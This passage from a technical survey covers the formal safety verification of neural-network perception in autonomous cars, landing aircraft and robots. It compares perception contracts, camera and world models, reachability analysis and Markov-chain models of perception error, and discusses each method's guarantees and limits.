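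By the formula for V, the line of these states passes through 12 of the 40 cells in the coarsest grid and 22 of the 160 in the finest. Finer cells raise overall coverage partly because a smaller share of the map falls in cells containing these bad states. They also let the regression follow the network's bias more closely. Coverage also rose when Hsieh and colleagues tested the same models under narrower conditions, on two-lane roads only, because the network's outputs varied less.

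They also tried other rules for the car, with quite different results near the centre of the map.

| Rule | Where coverage collapses near the centre |
|---|---|
| Combined heading and distance error must not increase | A diagonal band through the centre |
| Distance from the lane centre must not increase | A band of positions close to the lane centre |
| √(d² + ψ²) must not increase | A patch around the centre |
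| √(d² + ψ²) must stay at or below 1.27 | Nowhere |

The last rule, from the journal version, lets the error grow as long as the car stays within a fixed boundary, well inside the lane edge at 2 metres. Coverage remains low only in the corners of the map, where the car is far out and pointing further out. Hsieh and colleagues regard those states as truly unsafe.

The improvement in coverage needs careful interpretation. In the state worked through above, no percept can push the car past 1.27 in a single step, so the safe radius there is infinite. Where this is true of a whole cell, the model allows any output, so coverage of 100 per cent there is no evidence about the network. Keeping the car in its lane then depends entirely on the constraints in the outer cells. The grid also omits some states within the boundary of 1.27, which includes headings of up to 73 degrees, while the cells stop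 at 15. An allowed percept could turn a car that is half a metre from the centre and pointing 14 degrees outward to almost 20 degrees, where the model has no cell. A complete proof would have to cover those states as well.

Under the stricter rules, the failure occurs near the centre of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues consider it harmless because a centred, aligned car is in no danger. That is true of any single step, but a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre. On an ordinary drive, the network would therefore soon produce a percept outside the allowed set, and the conditional guarantee would no longer apply.

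The other case study is a small agricultural robot that drives between rows of crops, with a different network, different dynamics and a modified controller. The simulated fields held corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. According to the journal version, the robot hits the plants if it strays 0.38 metres from the middle of the row. The 2021 paper gave 0.228 metres, which is how far the cells extend. As with the car, coverage was near zero along the band and in the corners, and it improved with finer cells across grids of 25, 100 and 400 cells. This suggests that the method does not depend on one network, but both machines steer by the same two numbers, and both studies took place in simulation.

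For the journal version, the team also ran the car with M in place of LaneNet, drawing a random percept from the allowed set at each step. They used the coarsest model and made 50 runs of three seconds each. On average, the tracking error was close to that of the car with LaneNet. This supports M as a description of typical behaviour, but random draws rarely produce the worst sequence of percepts, which a safety proof has to cover.

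### The cost of size

For two percepts, each cell has seven numbers: four in the matrix A, two in the vector b, and the radius. A model with 40 cells has 280 numbers, and one with 160 cells has 1,120. The finest model of the crop-row robot has 2,800. Models with more cells give better coverage but are longer to read.

Each cell is easy to understand. An assessor can read that when the car is between 90 and 120 centimetres from the centre, the network tends to report it some distance too far left, and that the car tolerates a further error of a certain size. It is harder to read 160 such statements and notice that one is wrong. A coverage map summarises how well the model fits, but not what it allows. In the journal version, Hsieh and colleagues say that a firm claim of intelligibility would need user studies.

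More percepts make the problem much worse, because with k percepts each cell has k² + k + 1 numbers and the number of cells grows exponentially with k. An aircraft that estimates five quantities, with eight intervals for each, would have 32,768 cells and just over a million numbers, too many for the model to be intelligible in any useful sense. The journal version tests a remedy that cuts the map into four quadrants and divides each into eight bands by the size of the tracking error. The model then has 32 cells and 224 numbers, and the number of bands need not grow with the number of percepts. The maps still showed low coverage around the centre and in the same two corners.

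### What the proof leaves open

The main objection, which holds for any substitution proof, is that the result applies to the real car only if the network stays within M, and tests show that in many cells it does not. The radius does not depend on how widely the network's errors scatter, so two networks with the same average bias, one steady and one erratic, would get the same model and the same proof and differ only in coverage.

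Hsieh and colleagues called M an abstraction in 2021 but an "approximate abstraction" in the journal version, where they say the safety proof depends on "a strong assumption" that M contains the real percepts. A 99 per cent guarantee over 30 seconds allows about one percept in 30,000 to fall outside M. In a cell with 90 per cent coverage, one in ten does, which is about 3,000 times as many.

In some cells the proof is also vacuous. If the fitted centre is itself unsafe, M allows no percepts, and the journal version counts the coverage as zero. The statement "every allowed percept keeps V from increasing" is then true only because there are no allowed percepts, so the check in step 4 can pass without providing any evidence that the car is safe in that cell.

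The analysis is still useful because it makes it possible to state what the network has to get right, which nobody could do before. It gives each cell a requirement that a tester can check on a single labelled image, and it maps where the network fails that requirement. In this role, M is more a specification for the network than a description of it.

### Perception contracts and decision trees

Later work calls such a specification a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as requiring that M contain the real percepts over a stated range of environments and that the loop with M stay inside an invariant set. The same paper also applies contracts in reverse, inferring the true state from a percept while the system is running. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), the controller receives an estimate of the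 perception error.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replace the circular sets with decision trees. They judge a percept by whether the car preserves the invariant when acting on it, not by how close the percept is to the truth. To build the contract, a learning program receives safe pairs of true and reported values from labelled images and proposes a tree that accepts all of them. A checking program then looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair to its data as a forbidden example and proposes a new tree. The contract is complete when the checker finds no such pair.

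One of their trees, for a single region of the lane, shows what this makes possible. Write y and θ for the car's true position and heading, measured to the left, and d and ψ for the reported values. In their sign convention a correct report has d = −y and ψ = −θ, so y + d is the distance error and θ + ψ the heading error. The tree accepts a percept under these conditions:

- if (y + d) + (θ + ψ) is at least 0.163, it must also be below 0.415, and y + θ − ψ must be at least 0.859;
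- otherwise, θ + ψ must be below 0.132.

Suppose the rule applies to a car 0.8 metres left of centre and pointing 0.05 radians further left, and that the network reports the heading correctly. The rule then allows the network to report the car as up to 41 centimetres closer to the centre than it is. It also allows the network to overstate the car's distance from the centre by any amount, because that only makes the car steer harder towards it. The worked example above had the same asymmetry, which a circle cannot represent because it allows equal errors in both directions.

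This tree has four thresholds, while a cell of the earlier model had seven numbers. Being shorter does not quite make it clearer, because the rule is readable only after the change of variables above and still adds metres to radians. Astorga and colleagues believe that people can interpret such contracts but could not easily write them.

They also relaxed the invariant because, as the coverage maps had shown, even a very accurate network may place the car on the wrong side of the centre when it is almost exactly there. The relaxed invariant requires that √(d² + ψ²) not exceed its present value or a fixed threshold, whichever is larger. With a threshold of 1.0, the car can move freely within about a metre of the centre, and the failures there disappear.

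Two details limit what the resulting contracts establish. First, the checker uses approximate arithmetic and sometimes flags pairs that the tree already excludes. A more exact program filters out these false alarms, but if only false alarms remain, Astorga and colleagues treat the contract as safe while acknowledging that they have not strictly proved it. Second, LaneNet really fails in some regions, such as those where the car is far from the centre and points outward. Some recorded images there produce percepts that would steer the car off the road, so the team had the learner accept only the safe images from those regions. The network is therefore already known to violate the contract there, and the safety theorem does not apply to the car in those regions.

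### Automatic landing

Both methods so far start from the safety rule and accept whatever coverage results. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) fixes the coverage first, then removes operating conditions, one portion at a time, until the safety proof succeeds.

The main case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Its approach begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the landing. The environment varies only in the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

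The procedure begins with a contract for the whole range of lighting conditions. Regression gives the centre of each allowed set, as before, but the data now also determine the radius, which must be large enough for the set to contain a chosen share of the recorded percepts. Li and colleagues chose 90 per cent, with a margin of one percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence, which takes about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. Another program then computes the reachable set, all the states the aircraft could reach if it received any of the allowed percepts, and checks whether it stays inside the boxes throughout. If it does, the contract is correct. Otherwise, the procedure splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes some lighting conditions and fits a new contract. The removals narrow the range towards a nominal environment, in which at least one landing succeeds.

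For a narrow range of starting positions, the procedure succeeded after 12 rounds, with measured coverage of 92.4 per cent. The conditions it kept form an irregular region that an engineer would have been unlikely to guess. It excluded most very dim and very bright ambient light. It also excluded a region close to normal brightness, where glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but in dimmer ambient light, the sun supplied the missing brightness and the system worked. An ODD that required "normal daylight" would have included the glare and excluded usable conditions.

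The team then flew 30 random landings within the remaining conditions, using the real perception code, and all 30 stayed inside the boxes. About 1.4 per cent of the percepts fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing, yet only one landing left the computed reachable set. Occasional bad percepts evidently do little harm here, although the proof does not cover landings that contain them. The 30 landings are fairly weak evidence on their own, because by the formula for clean runs they show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one landing in ten would fail.

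Of ten further landings under the rejected conditions, eight failed and two succeeded. The procedure rejects every condition it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe.

A drone that flies through a series of gates was harder. Its position estimates were so sensitive that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70 per cent coverage, and the proof required narrowing the range of fog and light 23 times. The resulting boundary is informative, since all 20 test flights inside the remaining conditions succeeded and 19 of 20 outside them failed. But at 70 per cent coverage, nearly a third of percepts can fall outside the contract, so the formal guarantee for the real drone is weak. In the test flights, 93.6 per cent of percepts stayed within the contract.

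### Telling a coarse model from a real fault

The usual way to tell a false alarm from a real fault is to replay the unsafe run. An engineer puts the simulated car in the same state, renders images for the environments in the ODD and checks what the network reports. If the network produces the dangerous percept, the fault is real. If not, the engineer tightens the model to exclude that percept and repeats the analysis. Software engineers call this counterexample-guided refinement. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia) applies a related idea to build simple perception models together with controllers that tolerate their errors, for lane keeping and automatic braking.

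Replaying a counterexample is less conclusive for cameras than for ordinary programs. The network will hardly ever output exactly the numbers in the counterexample, so someone has to decide how close the match must be. Even if a thousand images fail to reproduce the percept, another image might still produce it.

Li and colleagues check the whole reachable set instead of searching for a particular percept. Suppose the aircraft must be between 50 and 60 metres high at some moment. If the computed set spans 55 to 65 metres, the real aircraft could be at 57 or at 63, so the procedure has to refine the contract. If the set spans 62 to 70 metres, every run in it is too high. A contract that contains all the real percepts has a reachable set that contains all the real runs, so the real aircraft must also be too high, however coarse the contract is.

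They tested this on a wider range of starting positions, with heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. After splitting the starting states five times and narrowing the environment eight times, the procedure reported a group of starting states and lighting conditions from which the landing must fail. All 30 simulated landings from it did fail. The simulations were necessary because the argument depends on complete coverage, and the contract guaranteed only about 90 per cent.

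Li and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with one answer or the other if the contracts fit ever more closely as the conditions narrow and the system passes or fails with some margin. Because the conditions always narrow towards the nominal environment, any counterexample includes that environment. A fault that occurs only in glare therefore appears as a missing piece of the ODD, never as a counterexample, and engineers who look only at the counterexamples would overlook it.

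The guarantee also assumes that images encountered in use have the same distribution as the training data. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) also aim to find safe conditions, but require the system to converge on its intended course within them. They present these contracts as a strict generalisation of the invariant-based ones.

A real counterexample may not be caused by the network, either. An aircraft that begins its approach 20 metres too high or too low may be unable to get back into the boxes in time even if its controller receives its exact position. An engineer can check this by repeating the failing landings with the true position in place of the network's estimate, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet. If the aircraft still fails, retraining the network will not help, and the engineer has to change the controller or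 restrict the starting positions.

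## Modelling the camera and the scene

A perception contract replaces the camera and the neural network together. Another family of methods keeps the real network h, whose code engineers have, and puts a model g in place of the camera alone. The model takes the state x and a few extra numbers z, called latents, which stand for whatever else affects the picture, such as the light. If z can take any value in a set Z, the analysis has to allow the percepts

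M(x) = { h(g(x, z)) : z ∈ Z }

The network determines these sets, so nobody has to fit them or derive them from a safety rule. But software now has to analyse every parameter of the network, and the proof covers only the images that g can generate.

### Drawing the runway from geometry

If the scene is simple enough, g can be derived from geometry. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models an aircraft approaching a runway. The runway is represented by two straight edge lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and the camera is an ideal pinhole camera with 16 by 16 pixels. A pixel is on if an edge line crosses it and off otherwise.

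Many verification tools for neural networks require units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs can represent only functions made of straight pieces. A camera is not such a function because it divides by distance, so a runway twice as far away looks half as wide. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state with the points at which the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, instead of with its position and pitch. The model then only has to test whether a line between two known points crosses the sides of a pixel. This takes only sums and comparisons of signs, which ReLUs can compute exactly. The resulting camera model is a network of about 35,000 ReLUs whose weights come from geometry instead of training.

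Together with the controller, this forms a single network from the aircraft's state to its pitch command. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 regions and calculated how much the command may vary within a region before the aircraft could reach a specified unsafe state. They then used a verification tool to check the network against that limit, which took 76 seconds per region on average, or about three and a half days for all of them. They report that the network passed, though their published timings cover only a few hundred regions. The analysis looks only 20 steps ahead, or two seconds of flight.

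Santa Cruz and Shoukry object to perception models such as that of Hsieh and colleagues because only samples support them. Their own model copies a pinhole camera exactly, but no proof connects a pinhole camera looking at two lines to a real camera above a real runway. The controller they verified takes line drawings without shadows, haze or noise as its input. A real aircraft would need other software to turn photographs into such drawings, and that software would be hard to specify for the same reasons as any other perception network.

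### Bounding every view of a reconstructed place

Gaussian splatting, a technique from computer graphics, builds a richer scene from photographs. It fits many soft coloured blobs to pictures of a real place, so that a program can draw the place from new viewpoints. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits for the colour of every pixel when a camera views such a scene from a continuous range of positions and angles. Every image the camera could take from that range is guaranteed to lie within these limits.

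To draw one pixel, a program projects each blob onto the image, works out how opaque it is at that pixel and blends the colours from front to back. Most of these operations are continuous, so straight lines can bound them from above and below. The order is harder to handle because it can change as the camera moves. If several blobs could be in front, combining the worst cases of every possible order can give an upper bound brighter than the pixel would be in any real image. Li, Ji and colleagues replace the sorting with a comparison of each pair of blobs, which lets them bound each blob's contribution separately. Their program handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

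In a second paper called *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass these limits through networks that classify an image or estimate the camera's position. They treat the vision system on its own, without a controller that moves the camera.

The guarantee is strong because it covers every viewpoint in the range and can include changes to the scene. But it applies to the reconstruction, which can differ from the real place. *View-Dependent Uncertainty Estimation of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) lists causes of such errors, including missing viewpoints, noise in the photographs and motion blur. An argument about the real camera would have to allow for these errors. *QuantileGS* (2026) proposes statistical bounds on colour errors in images rendered from such reconstructions, which could be a starting point.

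### A learned camera

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) summarises another way to model the camera, which is to use a learned surrogate, a network trained on examples to imitate it. Katz and colleagues trained one for the taxiing aircraft as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that produces images with a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real. This generator received the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent inputs, which were meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centre line or a gap is in view. They trained it on 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

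Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because their verification tool required a simpler design. They connected the smaller network's output to the controller's input, producing a combined network with four inputs instead of 128. They showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

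These guarantees depend on the choice of Z. The latents ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but the first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of that range. Katz and colleagues therefore cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the latent values. This is reasonable if the removed images were all unrealistic, but it means they chose what the proof covers after seeing its first results. They checked the cut by measuring how far each training image lies from the closest image the generator can produce, and found that the cut changed these distances little. They also used this measure to identify another small generator that had failed to learn the centre-line dashes.

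### How limits pass through a network

For each cell of states, the verification tool has to find the lowest and highest steering angle that the combined network can produce. The simplest method carries an interval through the network layer by layer. Take a tiny network with one input a between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and the output

y = max{a, 0} + max{−a, 0}

Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so the interval method gives y a range of 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two ReLUs are never active at the same time. The interval method misses this because it treats the ReLUs as unrelated, although both depend on a.

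Linear bound propagation keeps the connection between the two ReLUs by bounding each with straight lines in a. For a between −1 and 1, max{a, 0} never exceeds (a + 1)/2, and max{−a, 0} never exceeds (1 − a)/2. Adding these bounds cancels a and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact upper bound. In a large network the lines fit less well, and the gap between the computed and the true range grows from layer to layer. Splitting the input range reduces this gap. For a between 0 and 1, the first ReLU outputs a and the second outputs zero, so no gap remains. But every split adds computation, and networks with many inputs may need very many splits.

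### Why errors build up from step to step

Even exact limits on the steering do not give exact limits on the aircraft's path. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) distinguishes one-step error from multi-step error.

One-step error arises when the analysis combines the range of states with the range of commands as if they were unrelated. Suppose the heading error lies between −10 and 10 degrees and the controller removes half of it in one step. The true range afterwards is −5 to 5 degrees. An analysis that uses only the range of possible turns, −5 to 5 degrees, gives −15 to 15, because it includes cases where an aircraft pointing left turns further left. Smaller cells reduce the excess, but even for a cell one degree wide, the computed range in this example is three times as wide as the true one.

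Multi-step error arises when the analysis rounds its result up to whole cells before the next step. In Cai and colleagues' emergency braking benchmark, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. The analysis divides these ranges into a 100 by 100 grid, so each cell spans 60 centimetres and 0.3 metres per second. A car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a 0.05-second control step. If it starts at the edge of its cell, it can enter the next one, and the analysis must then include every position in that cell. The computed set therefore advances cell by cell until it reaches the obstacle, although the real car would stop within a few centimetres.

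Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error with composition, which analyses the equations of motion together with the network, so that each command stays linked to the state that caused it. They reduce multi-step error with unrolling, which joins several steps into one long network and rounds only at the end. The region in which the taxiing aircraft settles shrank from 661 cells with the method of Katz and colleagues to 383 with composition and 240 with two steps unrolled. Unrolling the second step raised the computing time from 51 hours to almost 4,000.

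For the braking car, composition alone proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three steps proved 2,669 safe. Simulation found unsafe runs from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

Slowing the controller from 20 decisions a second to 5 reduced the open cells from about 39 per cent to 3.5 per cent, because the car then moves further in each step and the rounding matters less. It also made the controller slightly worse, as unsafe runs started from 154 more cells. An engineer who compared the two designs by the number of cells proved safe would therefore have chosen the slower controller, even though it was worse.

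### Removing the latents

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, attribute much of the excess to the latents. A GAN's latents are random numbers without physical meaning. Geng and colleagues argue that engineers therefore have to choose wide ranges for them, which admit images the camera would never take. Their camera model, a deterministic world model, has no latents and generates one image per state.

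They also train the image model to be most accurate in the pixels that most affect the controller's action. To find these pixels, they cover one patch of an image after another and record how much the action changes, then weight the pixels accordingly in training. They add a penalty for any difference between the controller's responses to the generated image and the real one. On four simulated tasks, the computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

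However, a model that produces one image per state covers only one fixed set of conditions. If the camera passes the same spot at noon and at dusk, the model can match at most one of the two pictures. The model also depends on the controller used in training, so engineers would have to check it again after retraining the controller.

Latents do not always have wide ranges in practice either. The grayscale braking model of Cai and colleagues has four latents, each drawn in training from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proof restricts each latent to between −0.01 and 0.01, and a random draw of all four would fall within those limits about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers only a tiny part of the variation the generator learned, and the camera model it uses is probably close to deterministic.

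### A camera model with a sun in it

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latents but make them physical quantities. For a colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees overhead. The car's state determines the layout of the image, and the latent then adjusts its appearance at two points near the end of the network:

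new layer = (1 + γ(z)) × old layer + β(z)

Training sets the functions γ and β, each of which is a linear function of z plus a constant. Each multiplies or shifts a whole layer, so the sun can brighten, darken or recolour the scene but is unlikely to move the obstacle. Standard verification tools can bound every operation in the model, including this multiplication.

The colour model was trained and tested on 13,056 images from 240 simulated drives. The sun's altitude stayed fixed during each drive, but the analysis allows it to change at every step. Proofs obtained this way still hold for an ordinary drive, where the sun hardly moves, but a failure may be spurious if it depends on the sun jumping between frames.

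Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the older generators on images that their own models had not been trained on. Pixel error is the root mean square difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

| Task and camera model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, small GAN generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
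| Taxiing, smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing, largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking in grayscale, GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking in grayscale, world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking in colour, GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking in colour, world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The colour world model does better than a generator with about 130 times as many parameters, but the comparison is biased in its favour. It received the true altitude of the sun for each test image, while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range. In grayscale, where neither model had that information, the world model reduced the pixel error by 10 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in colour. The braking GANs may also have been trained on different scenes, since their training data are unpublished. For taxiing, the comparison favours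 the small GAN generator, which was trained on the test images, but it still did worse than the world model.

### Resolving the braking benchmark

The verification procedure of Akinwande and colleagues applies its analyses to each cell in this order:

1. Falsification simulates thousands of runs from random states and latents in the cell. One confirmed collision marks the whole cell as unsafe.
2. Forward analysis bounds the states that the car can reach, step by step, until it has certainly stopped. If the bounds are too loose, the procedure adjusts the bounding lines and splits the cell into up to 36 smaller ones, or 144 in a few cases.
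3. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps into one calculation, as Cai and colleagues did.
4. Backward analysis starts from the collision and works out which states could lead to it. The cell is safe if, at some step, the forward bounds contain none of those states.

| Braking benchmark, 10,000 cells | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN, three steps unrolled | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
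| Grayscale GAN, combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Backward analysis proved 3,774 of the grayscale cells safe after the other analyses had failed on them. Symbolic analysis proved only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not know why it helped so little. The grayscale run took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open. In the colour version, 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the complete grid would take 3,600 hours in total.

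A third of the cells are unsafe, but most of those failures have nothing to do with perception. The car slows at 2.53 metres per second squared with no braking command and at 7.93 with full braking. Applying the stopping-distance formula to these figures, which the paper does not do, suggests that about 3,300 cells contain a state from which no controller could stop in time. In about 3,800 others, the car stops in time even if the controller never brakes. Images can affect the outcome only in the remaining 2,900 or so. Since the grayscale analysis left no cell undecided, it must have proved about 2,750 of these safe and found failures in about 150.

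This is a large advance in verification, but not yet in knowledge of the real car. The complete result is for the GAN with the lowest structural similarity in the fidelity table, with its latents confined to ±0.01. The world model appears only in the colour version, where Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. In a test limited to ten hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original design and size. The network of the original design was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the replacement.

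### Whether the controller reacts alike

A surrogate can score well on image similarity and still cause the controller to respond wrongly. A distant obstacle may fill only four of the 1,024 pixels in a braking image. If the colour world model left it out, making those four pixels wrong by half the brightness range, the pixel error would rise only from 0.118 to 0.122, but the image would no longer show anything to brake for. A surrogate that produces poor images can also be adequate if its errors lie in parts of the scene that don't affect the controller's output.

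Small differences in how the controller reacts can matter too. From 20 metres per second, full braking stops the car in about 25 metres. If the real image makes the controller brake 10 per cent less hard than the drawn image does, the car needs almost 2 metres more, about three cells of the grid. Akinwande and colleagues include a disturbance term in their equations that could account for a mismatch of known size, but they set it to zero in both case studies.

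Two studies give some evidence about reactions. Katz and colleagues ran the controller's network on images from the simulator and on generated ones. The errors were similar, and the simulated taxi runs looked alike. Akinwande and colleagues plot the median and the middle half of the distances that the perception network reads from drawn and held-out images. A safety proof depends on the extreme readings, which such a plot omits. The coverage of M on real images would be more direct evidence, but neither study reports it, nor does the one by Cai and colleagues. All three use simulated images, so even full coverage would not show whether the results hold for a real camera.

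### What physical latents make readable

An assessor can compare a proof that holds for sun altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees directly with the ODD, but cannot tell whether a proof that holds for latents between −0.8 and 0.8 includes dusk. Similarly, if a collision occurs only when the sun is below 10 degrees, a designer can understand the failure and act on it, either by collecting more images in low sun or by excluding low sun from the ODD.

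This makes the scope of the claim intelligible, but not the model itself. The colour world model still has about 29,000 trained parameters, and nobody can tell from them how it renders a car. By contrast, each of the 280 numbers in the coarsest lane-keeping model of Hsieh and colleagues had a stated role.

A physical label may also imply effects that the model cannot fully reproduce. A low sun makes shadows longer, but a model that adjusts whole layers at once has little ability to change a shadow's shape. Fremont and colleagues found that shadows were among the causes of failure in TaxiNet, so a proof "for all sun altitudes" could miss an important case. Rain, fog, worn paint and other kinds of obstacle would each need their own latent. A simulator can label every image with these conditions. For real footage, the sun's altitude can be calculated from the time and place, but someone would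 have to measure how worn the paint was.

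## Modelling perception errors as probabilities

A perception contract or a camera model gives the percepts that are possible in each state, but not how often each one occurs, so even a rare error can make the proof fail. Engineers can instead count how often the network makes each error and use those frequencies in the model to calculate a probability of failure. This works even when the network's errors are too large for a proof that covers every case.

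### From counts to a Markov chain

Suppose an aircraft on a runway can be in one of three bins: left, centre or right. Testers collect images with known positions, run the network on them and count how often it reports each bin for each true position.

| True position | Reported left | Reported centre | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 160 | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Centre | 50 | 900 | 50 | 1,000 |
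| Right | 10 | 30 | 160 | 200 |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each report for each true position. For example, an aircraft on the left has an 80 per cent chance of being reported correctly and a 5 per cent chance of being reported on the right.

The controller and the aircraft's motion also need discrete models. Suppose the controller steers one bin to the right when the network reports "left", one bin to the left when it reports "right", and straight ahead otherwise. An aircraft in the centre then stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to one side with probability 0.1. From either side, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.15 and steers off the runway with probability 0.05.

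This is a Markov chain, a system that moves between a fixed list of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. If the aircraft starts in the centre, its chance of being at one side is 0.1 after one step and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.105 after two. It can leave the runway only from a side, so the probability that it does so within three steps is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.105 × 0.05 = 0.01025

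or about 1 per cent. The network's accuracy, 87 per cent over all 1,400 images, would not have given this figure. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, do the same calculation for much larger chains.

### TaxiNet as a chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet. They divided position into five bins and heading into three, and made a separate table for each from the 11,108 test images. The network assigns position to the correct bin in 62 per cent of images and heading in 70 per cent. It classifies heading correctly in 96 per cent of images where the aircraft points left, but in only 52 per cent where it points right.

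Their model starts with the aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. Working through the published tables and code gives a 0.9 per cent chance that it leaves the taxiway within three moves, and a 1.7 per cent chance that it turns more than 35 degrees. Within nine moves, these chances rise to about 7 and 9 per cent.

The team also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They ran the network on 5,554 other images and looked for patterns of internal activity that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard rejects any image that produces one of these patterns, and it rejected 17.9 per cent of the test images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. With the guard, the two probabilities for three moves fall to about 0.4 and 0.8 per cent.

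Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small probability of aborting as a sign that this mechanism works well. But the model treats each picture as an independent draw, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If the guard rejected the first picture because of glare, it would probably reject the next nine as well, so the real system could abort far more often than the model predicts.

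### How much the counts can be trusted

Each probability in the table is an estimate from a limited number of images. In the three-bin example, the rate of left-right confusion comes from 10 images in 200, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. The three-step risk is 0.5 per cent if the rates for both sides are at the bottom of that interval and 1.8 per cent if they are at the top. The confidence that both rates lie in their intervals is only 90 per cent, by the addition rule.

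For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated such intervals with FACT, which allows for uncertainty in all the entries at once. FACT could analyse no more than three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM analyses 29 moves in less than a tenth of a second when it treats the estimates as exact. Interval Markov decision processes include this uncertainty in the model by giving each probability a range.

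To get even that far, the team had to leave out every error that never occurred in their data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway produced a report of "right". By the formula for clean runs, the true rate of that error could still be 0.75 per cent. In the one case they could compute both ways, including such errors hardly changed the interval. That is reassuring for a horizon of two moves, but rare errors have more chances to affect the result over a longer one.

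The intervals also assume that the images are independent. If they were consecutive frames from a few taxi runs, neighbouring images would be almost identical and the intervals would be too narrow.

### Errors that persist

A Markov chain of this kind draws a new perception error at every step, regardless of what happened at the previous step. But real errors often last, because the shadow or glare that caused an error in one frame is still there in the next.

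The three-bin example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fifth of all runs take place in glare, and the light stays the same throughout a run. The network's reports have these probabilities:

| Light | Centred aircraft reported at a side | Side aircraft reported correctly | Side aircraft reported as centred | Side aircraft reported on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
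| Glare | 30% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Four parts clear, one part glare | 10% | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The last row is the original table, so a tester who pooled all the images would notice nothing unusual. In clear light, the aircraft never leaves the runway. In glare, it is at one side with probability 0.3 after one step and 0.375 after two, so its chance of leaving within three steps is (0.3 + 0.375) × 0.25, or 16.9 per cent. A fifth of runs are in glare, so the overall risk is 3.4 per cent, more than three times the 1 per cent that the pooled chain gave.

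Over a long run, the pooled chain overestimates the risk instead. After 100 steps it puts the risk at about 41 per cent, when the real figure is about 20 per cent, because nearly all the runs in glare have failed and none of the others ever will. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a pooled table is cautious, or correct its error with a fixed safety factor.

### A separate table for each condition

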